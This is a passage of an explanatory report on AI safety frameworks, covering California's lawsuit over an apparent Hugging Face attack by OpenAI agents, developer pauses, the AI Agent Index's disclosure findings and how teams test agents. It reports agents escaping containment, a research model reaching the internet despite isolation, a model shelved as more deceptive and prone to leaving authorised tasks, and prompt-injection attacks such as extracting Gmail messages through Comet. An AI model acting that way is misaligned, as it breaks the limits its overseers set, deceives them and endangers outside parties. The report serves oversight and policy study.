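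In August, OpenAI called for SB 53 to go further, although it had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who thought stricter rules might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors.

As of July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed containment failures. KQED points out that the other companies may have had similar incidents without revealing them. A count of known incidents would therefore make companies that disclose their failures look less safe than those that don't.

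### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its precautions and failed to follow its own internal policies. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI has admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

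No court has ruled on these allegations. It is also unclear how OpenAI discovered the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's August account, however, the company traced the activity from an internal alert and then notified Hugging Face.

According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he challenges. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. It pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July, and said it would continue to work with the attorney general.

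The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of obstructing the state's investigation by withholding details of other incidents and answering subpoenas mainly with public material. OpenAI could have been unusually open about one incident while withholding information about others. METR's report doesn't resolve this because its scope excluded any wider pattern of incidents.

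The title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to businesses generally. A case under these laws could depend on whether OpenAI's public statements about its testing were true, and would not require the attack to meet SB 53's definition of a reportable incident. A voluntary safety policy might then have legal consequences, because a company that advertises a precaution can mislead people by not taking it.

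### When developers held back

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a published rule affecting development. OpenAI's framework required the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level and restricted work on the model before confirming the result. Eleven days later, it reported that a significant number of Astra training and evaluation jobs were still on hold.

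Other work on Astra continued under the new security requirements, which OpenAI was still putting in place. Compliance with the framework depends on whether those requirements counted as adequate safeguards, a judgement OpenAI made itself. A strict reader could say that OpenAI halted only some of the work when the rule required it to halt all of it. OpenAI could answer that the rule allowed work to resume once the company had specified what was needed.

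The company went further than the framework's capability rule in some respects. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned training run. It cited both the Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities. The framework linked a halt to a model's capabilities, not to incidents, so managers seem to have chosen at least part of this pause without the framework calling for it.

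OpenAI again stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access despite the isolation introduced in August. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the tighter controls that followed, including frontier training with no live internet access.

Later that September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

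This decision was costly, but it is hard to attribute to the Preparedness Framework, whose thresholds concern what a model could help people do in biology, chemistry, hacking and AI research. A model could be below all of them and still deceive its users. OpenAI may have applied a firm internal pass mark for alignment, or its managers may have looked at the results and decided they were not good enough. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing the standard and knowing when OpenAI set it.

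In August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

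Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to a delay only under narrow conditions. Amodei presented the decision to delay as a way to pace development, so it looks like a choice by managers rather than a policy requirement. Its effect may be small, because smaller-scale research continues. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

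### Why breaches are hard to establish

To prove a breach, an outsider needs a clear rule, evidence that it applied and a record of what the company did. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was mainly about what the rule meant. After the Hugging Face attack, the record was unusually detailed, but the published rules for unreleased models were limited. In the case of the shelved release, the company's action was clear, but the standard behind it was not public.

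These cases don't show that developers generally ignore their frameworks. They are also weak evidence of compliance, because the frameworks let the companies decide most of the disputed points. Much of the uncertainty comes from the frameworks' loose wording, and some comes from the companies' secrecy.

Developers have a reasonable argument for keeping some of that freedom. OpenAI could restrict Astra before its tests were conclusive because its staff were allowed to use judgement. A rule that applied only after a confirmed result might have let the work continue longer and given the company a reason to delay the deciding test.

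But a framework can let managers be stricter than its rules without letting them be more lenient. For example, it could require monitoring of every test in which a capable model has tools and reduced safeguards, as a minimum. OpenAI now requires almost exactly this for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If its framework had contained the same rule in June, the unmonitored tests in July would have clearly breached it, and METR or a regulator could have established this from a list of the tests and the dates when monitoring was running.

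## What the makers of 30 deployed agents disclose

Many companies that sell AI agents do not train frontier models, so they have no frontier safety framework to follow. The 2025 AI Agent Index (Staufer et al., February 2026) covers these companies as well as frontier developers. It records the information publicly available about 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues presented the peer-reviewed paper that June at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

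### How 95 candidates became 30 agents

The researchers used ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to list 95 candidates, which they compared with existing databases of agents. They then applied three sets of criteria. First, an agent had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own and change things on a computer. Second, it had to be prominent, which meant having 10,000 online searches, 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, or a developer that was worth at least $1 billion or belonged to a major industry group. Third, the public had to be able to use it for general work without programming it.

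The online shop's refund agent would fail the last test because it does only one job, but the Index includes platforms on which a shop could build one, such as Salesforce's Agentforce. The 30 agents are 12 chat agents, five browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms, which businesses use to automate their work. They are well-known products, mostly from large companies, and smaller developers may disclose more or less.

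The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in total. Seven of them divided up the work by field, so one person judged sandboxing for all 30 agents, for example. A second person reviewed every entry, and the team settled 37 disagreements through discussion. They also used GPT-5.2 with web search to look for errors in the entries, and checked its suggestions by hand.

In December 2025, the researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries. About 23% responded, but they gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. Most entries therefore depend on what the researchers could find themselves.

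### What the safety fields contain

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety: guardrails, sandboxing, the risks the developer evaluated, its test results, outside testing, benchmarks, programmes for reporting flaws, and known incidents. Across the 30 agents, the researchers found no information for 135 of the 240 safety entries, or 56%. The missing share was 66% for enterprise platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, while Kimi and Manus had information in only one.

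The 56% figure combines different kinds of gap. An empty field for known incidents may simply mean that there were none, and the benchmark field mainly covers what an agent can do, not how safe it is. The separate counts are more useful:

| Finding | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No published results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information about outside testing | 23 |
| Refers to a company safety framework | 15 |
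| No documentation of a safety framework | 10 |
| Documents sandboxing or similar isolation | 9 |
| No documented guardrails | 9 |
| Documents a way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Acts autonomously with no documented way to stop it | 4 |
| No documented practice of identifying itself as AI by default | 21 |
| Has a programme for reporting security flaws | 18 |
| Reports scores on capability benchmarks | 9 |

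Sandboxing means running an agent in an isolated environment to limit the damage from a mistake or an attack. The four agents without a documented stop control were Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Some enterprise platforms only let a customer stop all its agents at once or withdraw the deployment. If the refund agent started paying the wrong people, a shop using such a platform might have to shut down its other agents too.

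Enterprise platforms generally leave it to their customers to tell people they are dealing with AI. The EU's transparency rules began to apply in August 2026, seven months after the Index's cutoff, so the figure of 21 may be out of date.

Websites also have trouble identifying agents. Six of the agents use browser labels and internet addresses that make them look like people using Chrome. Seven publish stable identifiers that a website can check, and ChatGPT Agent also cryptographically signs each request. Without such identification, the shop could struggle to tell whether a customer or the customer's agent had asked for a refund.

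The AI Agent Index gives conflicting figures for outside testing. It reports no information about such testing for 23 of the 30 agents, so seven should have some, but the paper names only Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex. The Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry also lists an outside tester, SecureBio, so three is too low. Some of the tests covered the underlying model, not the agent. For example, the Index lists four outside organisations under ChatGPT that had tested GPT-5.

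The paper also gives two different counts of agents with their own system cards. The main findings list four (ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use), while the case study of ChatGPT Agent lists only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The counts may differ because they use different definitions of an agent's own card. Claude Code's entry, for instance, relies on the card for the Opus 4.5 model, which has a section on the misuse of agents. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use does not have a separate entry among the 30.

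### Levels of autonomy

The Index rates autonomy by how much the user does, on a five-level scale that Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed in 2025:

| Level | The user's role |
|---|---|
| 1 | Directs the work, with help from the agent on request |
| 2 | Shares the planning and the work with the agent |
| 3 | Gives advice while the agent takes the lead |
| 4 | Steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs approval |
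| 5 | Watches, with no means of taking part |

Chat agents usually operate at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Agents on enterprise platforms operate at a low level while a customer is designing them and at levels 3 to 5 once they are running. An incoming email or a database change can then start them without anyone watching.

According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, 13 agents have "frontier levels of autonomy", but the developers of only four disclose safety evaluations of the agent itself. These are the same four products that the paper lists as having system cards.

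How much damage an agent can do depends on its tools and permissions as well as its level of autonomy. An agent that writes a shop's weekly sales summaries unsupervised is at level 5, but it can do less damage than a level 3 agent with access to the shop's bank account. A buyer would therefore need to know all three.

### Test results or security certificates

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish system cards that cover seven of the 30 agents and include tests for catastrophic risks, autonomy and misuse. Enterprise platforms mostly present safety as data security and compliance. They cite SOC 2 reports, ISO/IEC 27001 certificates for information security and, in some cases, ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for AI management. Five of the 30 agents had no documented compliance standard, while 25 had no published internal safety results.

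These documents cover different risks. A SOC 2 report could help the shop judge whether a platform keeps customers' addresses secure, but not how often an agent built on it would refund the wrong person. A frontier developer's system card might not cover mistaken refunds either, even if it discusses biological weapons in detail.

The makers of enterprise platforms have a reasonable explanation for publishing fewer test results, because customers choose the task, tools and permissions, and no single result would describe every agent on the platform. For seven of the 13 platforms, the makers describe guardrails that customers can set up but document no sandboxing. Makers could still build a few typical agents with the default settings, test them with hidden instructions and look-alike accounts, and publish the results as a starting point for customers' own tests.

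In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer argues that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by focusing on the underlying model, although planning, tools and memory also determine how an agent behaves. Apart from those of Chinese developers, nearly all the agents in the Index use GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The agents' makers can therefore point to extensive tests by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google without having tested their own scaffolding. Nine agents let customers choose between models from different companies, so even a test of the whole agent might not cover the model a customer uses.

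### How three agents divide responsibility

Staufer and colleagues examined one agent of each type in more detail.

| | ChatGPT Agent | Perplexity Comet | HubSpot Breeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Chat | Browser | Enterprise platform |
| Who makes the model | OpenAI | Unclear from public information | OpenAI |
| Who builds the agent | OpenAI | Perplexity | HubSpot and its customer |
| Where it acts | A virtual computer run by OpenAI | The user's browser | Mainly the customer's business data and tools |
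| Autonomy level | 2 to 4 | 4 to 5 | 1 to 3 during design, 5 when it starts automatically |
| Safety evidence at the end of 2025 | System card with test results | Research on prompt injection, but no results for Comet | Certificates, and an outside test without published results |

**ChatGPT Agent.** OpenAI controls the model, the scaffolding and the virtual computer, so it can test them together. It published the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) on the day it released the agent. The tests covered prompt injection, attempts to get around the agent's refusals, invented facts, bias, hacking and biological risks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the safeguards for that level of risk as a precaution. The user must approve certain actions, such as purchases, and supervise some sensitive tasks.

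OpenAI does not control the websites the agent visits or the data sources a user connects. Users can also misjudge what they are asking for, because they use the same chat window for simple questions and for actions with real consequences. Someone who asks about a hotel may not expect the agent to start booking a room.

**Perplexity Comet.** Comet is a web browser made by Perplexity. Its agent can use sites where the user is logged in, and it reads web pages written by strangers. According to the AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry, users can stop the agent at any time but can do little to guide it while it works. Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results, outside tests or sandboxing for Comet. Perplexity did have a programme for reporting flaws, and had published research on defending browser agents against prompt injection.

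Website owners are affected too, although they may have no contract with Perplexity. Amazon objected that Comet did not identify itself as an agent, and has since taken legal action over Comet's use of its shop. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user works "just like a human assistant" and need not follow websites' rules for automated crawlers.

HubSpot Breeze customers create agents by filling in templates. HubSpot supplies the scaffolding and selects an OpenAI model automatically, while the customer writes the instructions and decides which actions need approval. Approval is required by default, but an agent that starts automatically can run without it. Breeze agents work mostly with internal databases and business tools, which limits the damage they can do outside the company.

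HubSpot reported that PacketLabs, a security-testing firm, had tested Breeze, but Staufer and colleagues found no disclosed methods or results. *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks*, an assessment by the security company Adversa AI, later reported that the test had confirmed that prompt injection was "not fully remediated".

If the shop built its refund agent on Breeze, OpenAI could test whether the model resists malicious instructions, and HubSpot could test whether its templates enforce permissions. Only the shop could test the agent with its own 30-day rule and $100 limit. But the shop could not inspect the model, and HubSpot could not foresee every way customers might use its templates. Each company could do its part properly and still leave the combination untested, unless a contract made one of them responsible for it.

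### When silence is misleading

The Comet entry shows that missing information does not always mean missing tests. It lists "None found" under outside testing, but Perplexity had hired the security firm Trail of Bits, which audited Comet in April 2025, before its July launch. Trail of Bits described the audit publicly in *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) on 20 February 2026, the same day that the University of Cambridge announced the Index. The entry accurately described the public record at the end of 2025.

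In the audit, Trail of Bits showed that an attacker could use Comet to extract private emails from a user's Gmail account. Perplexity's security lead said the work helped the company find and close gaps before launch, but other researchers still reported prompt injection vulnerabilities in Comet in 2025. Publishing the audit earlier would have let users know that Perplexity had commissioned a serious test and that this kind of attack worked.

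One counterexample doesn't show how often the inference fails. Silence is still some evidence, because a company with good results has a commercial reason to publish them, and every company in the Index had four weeks to point out anything the researchers had missed. Staufer and colleagues also found that developers who published capability scores often published no safety evaluations, which they describe as a weak form of "safety-washing". But a company may keep a test private because it describes flaws that attackers could use, or because its lawyers object. Few companies responded to the researchers, so few confirmed that their entries were complete.

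**Chinese companies.** The same caution applies to the five agents from companies incorporated in China. Staufer and colleagues write that only one of the five had a published safety framework and only one had documented compliance standards. A chart in their paper shows two of five (40%) for safety frameworks, but one of five fits the paper's overall totals better. With so few agents, a single document changes the result by 20 percentage points.

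Two native Chinese speakers checked the coverage, so language probably doesn't fully explain the gap. It could partly reflect which documents the researchers looked for. SOC 2 is an American report and FedRAMP is an American government programme, so a company that sells mainly in China has little reason to obtain either. That would not explain the absence of a safety framework or an international ISO certificate. Staufer and colleagues caution that Chinese companies may comply with standards without documenting it publicly, so the Index's finding that these companies published less does not show that they tested less.

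**Treating non-disclosure as a failure.** Some buyers may prefer to count only evidence they can see. Adversa AI's security rating for agents, AIRQ, deliberately does this. In Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026), Neelou explains that AIRQ uses public evidence and rewards companies for transparency, much as a corporate buyer would when choosing a supplier. AIRQ's report recommends that buyers require documented and tested sandboxing. It also found that an agent's ability to run tools best predicted how much damage it could do if compromised, accounting for 76% of the rating's own measure of that damage.

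This approach suits a shop choosing between two products, because it can't rely on a test it has never seen. The shop can also ask for confidential reports before it buys. However, an agent can fail because its maker published too little, so the 11% figure has the same weakness as an inference from the Index when used to estimate how many agents are secure.

### Has disclosure improved?

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), an earlier edition of the Index, documented 67 systems as they stood on 31 December 2024. The two editions are hard to compare.

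| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 67 | 30 |
| Fields for each system | 33 | 45 |
| Developers who responded | 36% | 23% |
| Safety policy or framework | 13 (19%) | 15 (50%) |
| Internal safety results | 5 (7%) | 5 (17%) |
| Information about outside testing | 6 (9%) | 7 (23%) |

The number of agents with internal safety results stayed at five, and their share more than doubled only because the second edition covered fewer agents. Of the 67 systems in the first edition, 18 came from universities, which had less reason to publish a company-style safety policy. The second edition concentrated on prominent products, whose makers tend to have more staff for such work. The researchers also kept only nine fields unchanged between editions. Asking the same questions about the same products each year would be a better test of progress.

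Staufer and colleagues have also revised the 2025 edition since its launch. In February, the University of Cambridge reported 198 empty fields out of 1,350, known security incidents or concerns for five agents, and missing safety information in 64% of browser agents' fields. The current figures are 227 empty fields, eight agents with incidents or concerns, and 60% for browser agents. The counts of 25 agents without internal results and 23 without information on outside testing have not changed. The AI Agent Index website still accepts corrections, but its entries describe products as they were at the end of 2025, so they do not cover later disclosures such as the agent tests in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card.

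A longer-running index of model developers suggests that companies can become less open over time. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) has scores for six companies in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The two that scored highest in 2023 scored lowest in 2025. OpenAI, for example, named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not disclose a provider in 2025.

Those scores also reflect a change in method. The index's researchers wrote the company reports in 2023, but most companies wrote their own in the next two years. This is partly why their disclosures grew longer, so page count is a poor guide to how much a company reveals.

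## How teams that build agents test and document them

Public disclosures contain little about how development teams work, so researchers have interviewed engineers and examined the code and tests of open-source agents. They found plenty of tests for the ordinary software around the model, but far fewer for the model's instructions, decisions or resistance to attack.

### Four studies of development work

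*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) asked practitioners how they build and evaluate agents. The other three studies examined code. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) classified tests by what they check, in both finished applications and the toolkits that programmers use to build agents. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how thoroughly existing tests exercise an agent's code. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) looked for both tests and safeguards.

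| Study | Sample | Method | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 20 teams, and 86 survey responses about agents in production or pilots | Interviews and a survey, April to November 2025 | Volunteers, with only about 30 answers to some questions |
| Hasan and colleagues | 377 tests from 39 toolkits and 382 from 439 applications | Classification by hand | Python projects only |
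| Xiong and colleagues | 10 agents with at least 10,000 stars on GitHub | Running the tests and planting faults | Only popular projects with a working set of tests |
| Dai and colleagues | 157 projects with at least 100 stars, as of May 2026 | Review of code, tests and documentation | Finds tests and safeguards, but not whether they work |

A company can publish its code and keep its evaluations private, so, as with the AI Agent Index, a lack of public evidence does not always mean that the company ran no tests.

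### Which parts get tested

Hasan and colleagues found that 30% of the tests in toolkits and 39% of those in applications covered tools and similar supporting software. In both, about 5% covered the model and about 1% covered prompts. In older machine-learning software, 24–30% of testing effort typically went into the model. A refund agent tested like the applications in the study would have many checks that its lookup tool returns the right order, but hardly any that it still asks for confirmation after someone rewords its instructions.

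Ten projects contained about 70% of all the tests in applications, so these percentages describe the tests as a whole rather than the typical project. Many other projects had hardly any tests. Of 1,144 actively developed applications, only 439 had more than one test file with a standard name.

Teams leave gaps even in their tests of the ordinary code that handles the model's output. In the refund agent, this would include the code that reads the model's request for a $40 refund and passes it to the payment tool. Xiong and colleagues found that tests ran 44% of the lines in such code on average, ranging from 5% to 93%. They also planted small faults in the code, and the tests caught 34% of them. A test can run a line of code without checking that the result is right. The tests for Kimi Code, the best-tested agent, ran 93% of these lines but caught only 71% of the faults.

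Test coverage was generally better for tool calls and permission checks, which have fixed formats, than for code that coordinates several agents. To see what the existing tests were missing, Xiong and colleagues built a tool that writes new ones. It found 122 bugs in the ten agents, 88 of them previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the researchers submitted the paper. But it detected only 43 of 250 past bugs from the projects, so even a much larger set of tests would miss many bugs.

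Tests against attacks are even rarer. Dai and colleagues found ordinary tests in 137 of the 157 projects, security or safety tests in 95, and some form of evaluation or red-teaming in 78. Only eight had tests specifically for prompt injection and similar attacks. Safeguards were much more common than tests for attacks. Of 152 projects that offered several ways to access similar capabilities, 142 had some kind of approval or authorisation control.

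### Why the model and its instructions get fewer tests

An ordinary software test checks for the same output every time, but an agent can word the same refund confirmation in many ways. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that the standard Python testing tools have no built-in way to check a sequence of actions, outputs that vary or side effects on other systems. Developers can set the model's "temperature", which controls randomness, to zero, but outputs may still vary. Hasan and colleagues found this kind of control in fewer than 1% of tests.

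A more common solution is to replace an outside component, such as the model or a payment service, with a stand-in that gives a scripted reply. Between a fifth and a quarter of the tests did this. The shop could use a stand-in to check that its software properly handles a $400 refund request. The test would be fast and repeatable but would not show how often the real model makes such a request.

Testing the real model requires repeated runs, as Singapore's guidance advises, and tools for analysing the results. *AgentAssay* (2026) reports that popular tools such as DeepEval and promptfoo lack statistical methods for handling results that vary between runs. The paper presents a rival tool, so its comparison is not independent.

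Correct answers can also be hard to define. Coding agents are relatively easy to check, because a program either passes its tests or doesn't. Pan and colleagues describe an AI agent used in insurance whose mistakes appear only later, as financial losses or delays in approving patients' care. Some teams in regulated fields spent months collecting and labelling test cases. One supplier gave each client different tools and dialogue, so no standard test would have suited them all.

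Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with expected answers. They relied on users' feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results. These methods use realistic requests, but customers may encounter a mistake before the team does. Of the other five, four built test sets from existing material such as logs and support tickets, and one had experts write the answers from scratch. The shop could build a test set from old refund requests, after checking that staff had decided them correctly.

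Finally, the model can change after testing. Hasan and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a smart-home agent that turns on the lights when a user says it is too dark to read. After an unannounced model update, the agent sometimes asks instead whether the user would like a lamp on. Both responses are reasonable, and a test of the lighting tool would still pass, but the product has become worse.

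Pan and colleagues found that new models could break agents whose prompts and scaffolding had been tuned to an older one, and at least one team kept running old models alongside new ones as a result. Evaluations can also be tuned to a particular model, so when a test fails after an upgrade, the team has to work out whether the agent is worse or the test is out of date.

### How teams judge the results

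In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 74% of respondents with deployed agents used human review, 52% used another model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. Many combined these methods. Only 31 people answered the question, so even if they were a random sample, the human review figure could be off by about 15 percentage points.

**Human review.** An expert can recognise a good answer without having to define one, but experts are slow, expensive and prone to automation bias. The survey's category includes both experts who grade test answers during development and experts who approve an agent's suggestions once it is in use. Approval can stop a mistake such as a bad refund, but the team learns little about the agent's error rate unless someone records what reviewers reject and change.

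**Automated rules** are better for checking exact facts, such as the amount of a refund, than for checking free text. *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (2026) tested evaluation tools on agents that analyse business data. One tool, which compared strings of text, always gave the same verdict on the same answer, but its verdicts on open-ended answers were not meaningful. For example, it could fail a correct answer because it was worded differently from the expected one.

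Developers can use another model to judge an agent's answers, since a model can assess varied wording far more cheaply than a person can. In one test that Hasan and colleagues describe, the judge checks whether an agent's answer names the right company and no other, and the answer passes if it scores at least 0.7. The developer still has to choose the threshold and check that the judge applies the criteria properly.

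A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. The *Comparative Analysis* found stable verdicts on repeated runs in 35 of 36 set-ups, but it recommends using the results to find patterns across many cases rather than to settle individual ones. If the judge and the refund agent misread the 30-day rule in the same way, the judge will consistently approve the agent's mistake.

All the interviewed teams that used model judges also used human reviewers. Some sent answers to experts when the judge had low confidence and checked a random sample of the rest. The random sample is important because it can catch errors the judge made with high confidence.

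Model judges seem much rarer in the tests that developers store with their code. Hasan and colleagues found DeepEval, a tool that uses them, in 1.1% of application tests and none of the toolkit tests. This difference may arise because the two studies cover different groups of developers, but teams may also use judges mainly in separate evaluations or after release.

Teams also need something to compare the results with. Only 39% of survey respondents had compared their agent with an alternative such as existing software or human staff. If the shop doesn't know how often its staff refund the wrong person, it can't tell whether the agent does better.

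### What teams write down

The four studies mainly count tests and safeguards, so they don't show how many teams keep good documentation, but they give some idea of what the documents contain.

**Instruction files** hold the instructions that the scaffolding sends to the model. Pan and colleagues found that about half of deployed agents had instructions shorter than 500 tokens (words or parts of words), while 12% had more than 10,000. Long instructions often grew as teams added exceptions, guardrails and company policies. An instruction file may be the most complete statement of what an agent is supposed to do, but it isn't evidence that the agent follows those instructions.

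**Change records** are partly automatic for projects on GitHub, which stores each edit with its author and date. The shop could use this history to see who changed the refund instructions in May, but it might not show why they changed them, who approved the change or whether anyone repeated the tests.

**Model cards** usually come from another company. Seventeen of the 20 interviewed teams used closed models from outside suppliers, and 59% of the surveyed agents used more than one model. A team could therefore have several model cards, none of which describes how the models work together in its agent.

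Logs can expose passwords as well as customers' details. Dai and colleagues found controls for managing or hiding such secrets in 99 of the 155 projects where credentials could leak. An auditor would need logs that leave out passwords but keep enough detail to reconstruct each action.

Test records can be more useful to an auditor than any of these. *AEVAL* (2026) describes a tool that saves a transcript, details of the set-up and a grading file for every run, and can repeat the tests whenever a developer changes the code. The tool shows that keeping detailed records need not take much extra work, but it is not evidence that many teams keep them.

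| Record | Would it satisfy an auditor? |
|---|---|
| Instruction file | Only as evidence of what the team told the agent to do |
| Change record | Yes, for a particular change, if it includes the reason, the approval and the repeated tests |
| Log | Yes, for the actions it covers, if it is complete and the agent cannot alter it |
| Model card | No, except as background on the underlying model |
| Test record | Yes, for the version tested, if it includes the pass mark and every failure |

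Teams may have little incentive to fill the gaps. When Pan and colleagues asked practitioners to rank their challenges, 38% put technical performance first and 3% put transparency and governance first. Only 29 people answered, so the 3% is one person.

### A proposed release-readiness check

Bousetouane's ProofAgent Index is meant to turn this kind of evidence into a decision about whether to release an agent. It gives the agent four scores out of 100. *E* measures its behaviour in adversarial tests, *Q* the quality of its instructions, tools and guardrails, *C* its compliance with relevant rules, and *G* the organisation's ability to monitor and control it. With equal weights, the index is their geometric mean:

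Index = (*E* × *Q* × *C* × *G*)^(1/4)

In the published trial, an agent needed 85 to count as "ready" and 65 to count as "ready with caveats". A low score reduces a geometric mean more than an ordinary average, but high scores elsewhere can still offset it. An agent with 30 for behaviour and 90 for everything else would have an index of about 68. The method therefore also includes "hard blocks", such as a critical safety failure, a breach of tool rules or missing compliance evidence, any of which keeps the final score below 65 whatever the other scores are.

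Bousetouane tested the index on 12 configurations, which combined two industries, three models and either weak or strong instructions and controls. He calculated each configuration's index from 25 conversational turns, then used ten turns with different traps to decide whether the agent passed or failed. Eight failed and four passed. The index had an AUC of 0.98, meaning the passing configuration had the higher index in 98% of pass-fail pairs (counting a tie as half).

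The published scores do not show that combining four measures helped. Every configuration that passed had a behaviour score of at least 96, and every one that failed had a score of about 52 or less. The behaviour score alone therefore separates the two groups perfectly, although the paper reports an AUC of only 0.80 for it. The hard blocks did not change any scores either, because all six blocked configurations already had an index below 57. Two of the three configurations rated "ready with caveats" later failed.

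The index has not been validated against what happens after release. The same company's software supplied both the tests that produced the scores and the tests that decided the outcomes, and AI models graded the agents. A better trial would be to calculate the index before launch, then have someone outside the company count failures in real use.

In a larger set of 10,000 test turns, the agent using the middle model failed on 50% of turns with weak instructions and controls, and on 0.5% with stronger ones. The trial changed the instructions, tools, guardrails and governance evidence together, so it can't show which mattered, but it suggests that a team can greatly improve an agent without changing its model.

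### Can limits replace tests?

Many teams make agents more reliable by restricting them. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Six of the interviewed teams let their agents read information but not change it. One such agent diagnoses faults in a company's systems and proposes repairs, which engineers carry out. These figures come from 2025, and teams may have relaxed their limits since.

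A small team may learn more from testing a few firm limits than from running a weak evaluation of everything the agent might do. If the shop removes the refund tool, it doesn't need to estimate how often the agent would pay the wrong person. If it keeps the tool but caps refunds in code, it can test the cap with a handful of requests around $100, because the code should treat the same request the same way every time. Estimating how often a model will break a written rule takes far more runs.

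But teams need to test the limits on every route to the action. Dai and colleagues warn that an action may require approval in an agent's interactive mode but not in its automatic mode. The shop's $100 cap would be little use if the agent could also reach the payment system through a plug-in that has no cap. One team interviewed by Pan and colleagues gave its agent the same permissions as the user, but found the agent could get around them when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

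Limiting how many steps an agent can take is a weaker safeguard than limiting what it is allowed to do, because an agent can send money to the wrong account in a single step. Even a read-only agent could cause harm by showing one customer another's address, or by giving staff a false summary that leads them to approve a bad refund. In the survey, 69% of systems retrieved confidential or sensitive data.

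A team can reasonably skip tests of actions that the agent's limits make impossible, but it still has to test everything the agent can do within those limits. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes human checkpoints and stopping conditions alongside tool tests and sandbox evaluations, not as substitutes for them. If the shop later raises its cap to $1,000, it will need to run the tests of larger refunds that it could skip under the old cap.

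## How companies adopt responsible-AI frameworks, and what holds them back

Many companies now have policies and staff for "responsible AI", the industry's usual name for work on the fairness, safety, privacy and accountability of AI systems. Researchers have studied this work closely for older kinds of AI, but much less for agents. Their findings suggest that companies find it fairly easy to write a policy, but harder to give the people who must apply it enough training, time and authority.

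### What 161 studies found

The broadest evidence comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026), a review of 161 peer-reviewed studies in which researchers interviewed, surveyed or observed people who work on AI in companies. The reviewers searched databases in several disciplines, followed citations until they found no new studies, and grouped the findings by theme.

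Studies from 2019 to 2022 mostly describe improvised work by individuals who cared about the subject. Developers sometimes discovered bias by accident, and many teams kept no record of how they chose their data or metrics. From 2023, researchers increasingly met employees whose job descriptions included responsible AI, and found companies with steering committees, internal audits and set procedures for fairness tests. Documentation also became more common. Some teams built databases of user-reported failures, and some employers began to judge staff partly on the quality of their documentation.

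Most of the evidence for this trend comes from comparing different people at different companies, so the trend could partly reflect differences in who took part. One study avoided that problem by interviewing the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023. They also described a shift towards treating AI ethics as an important issue.

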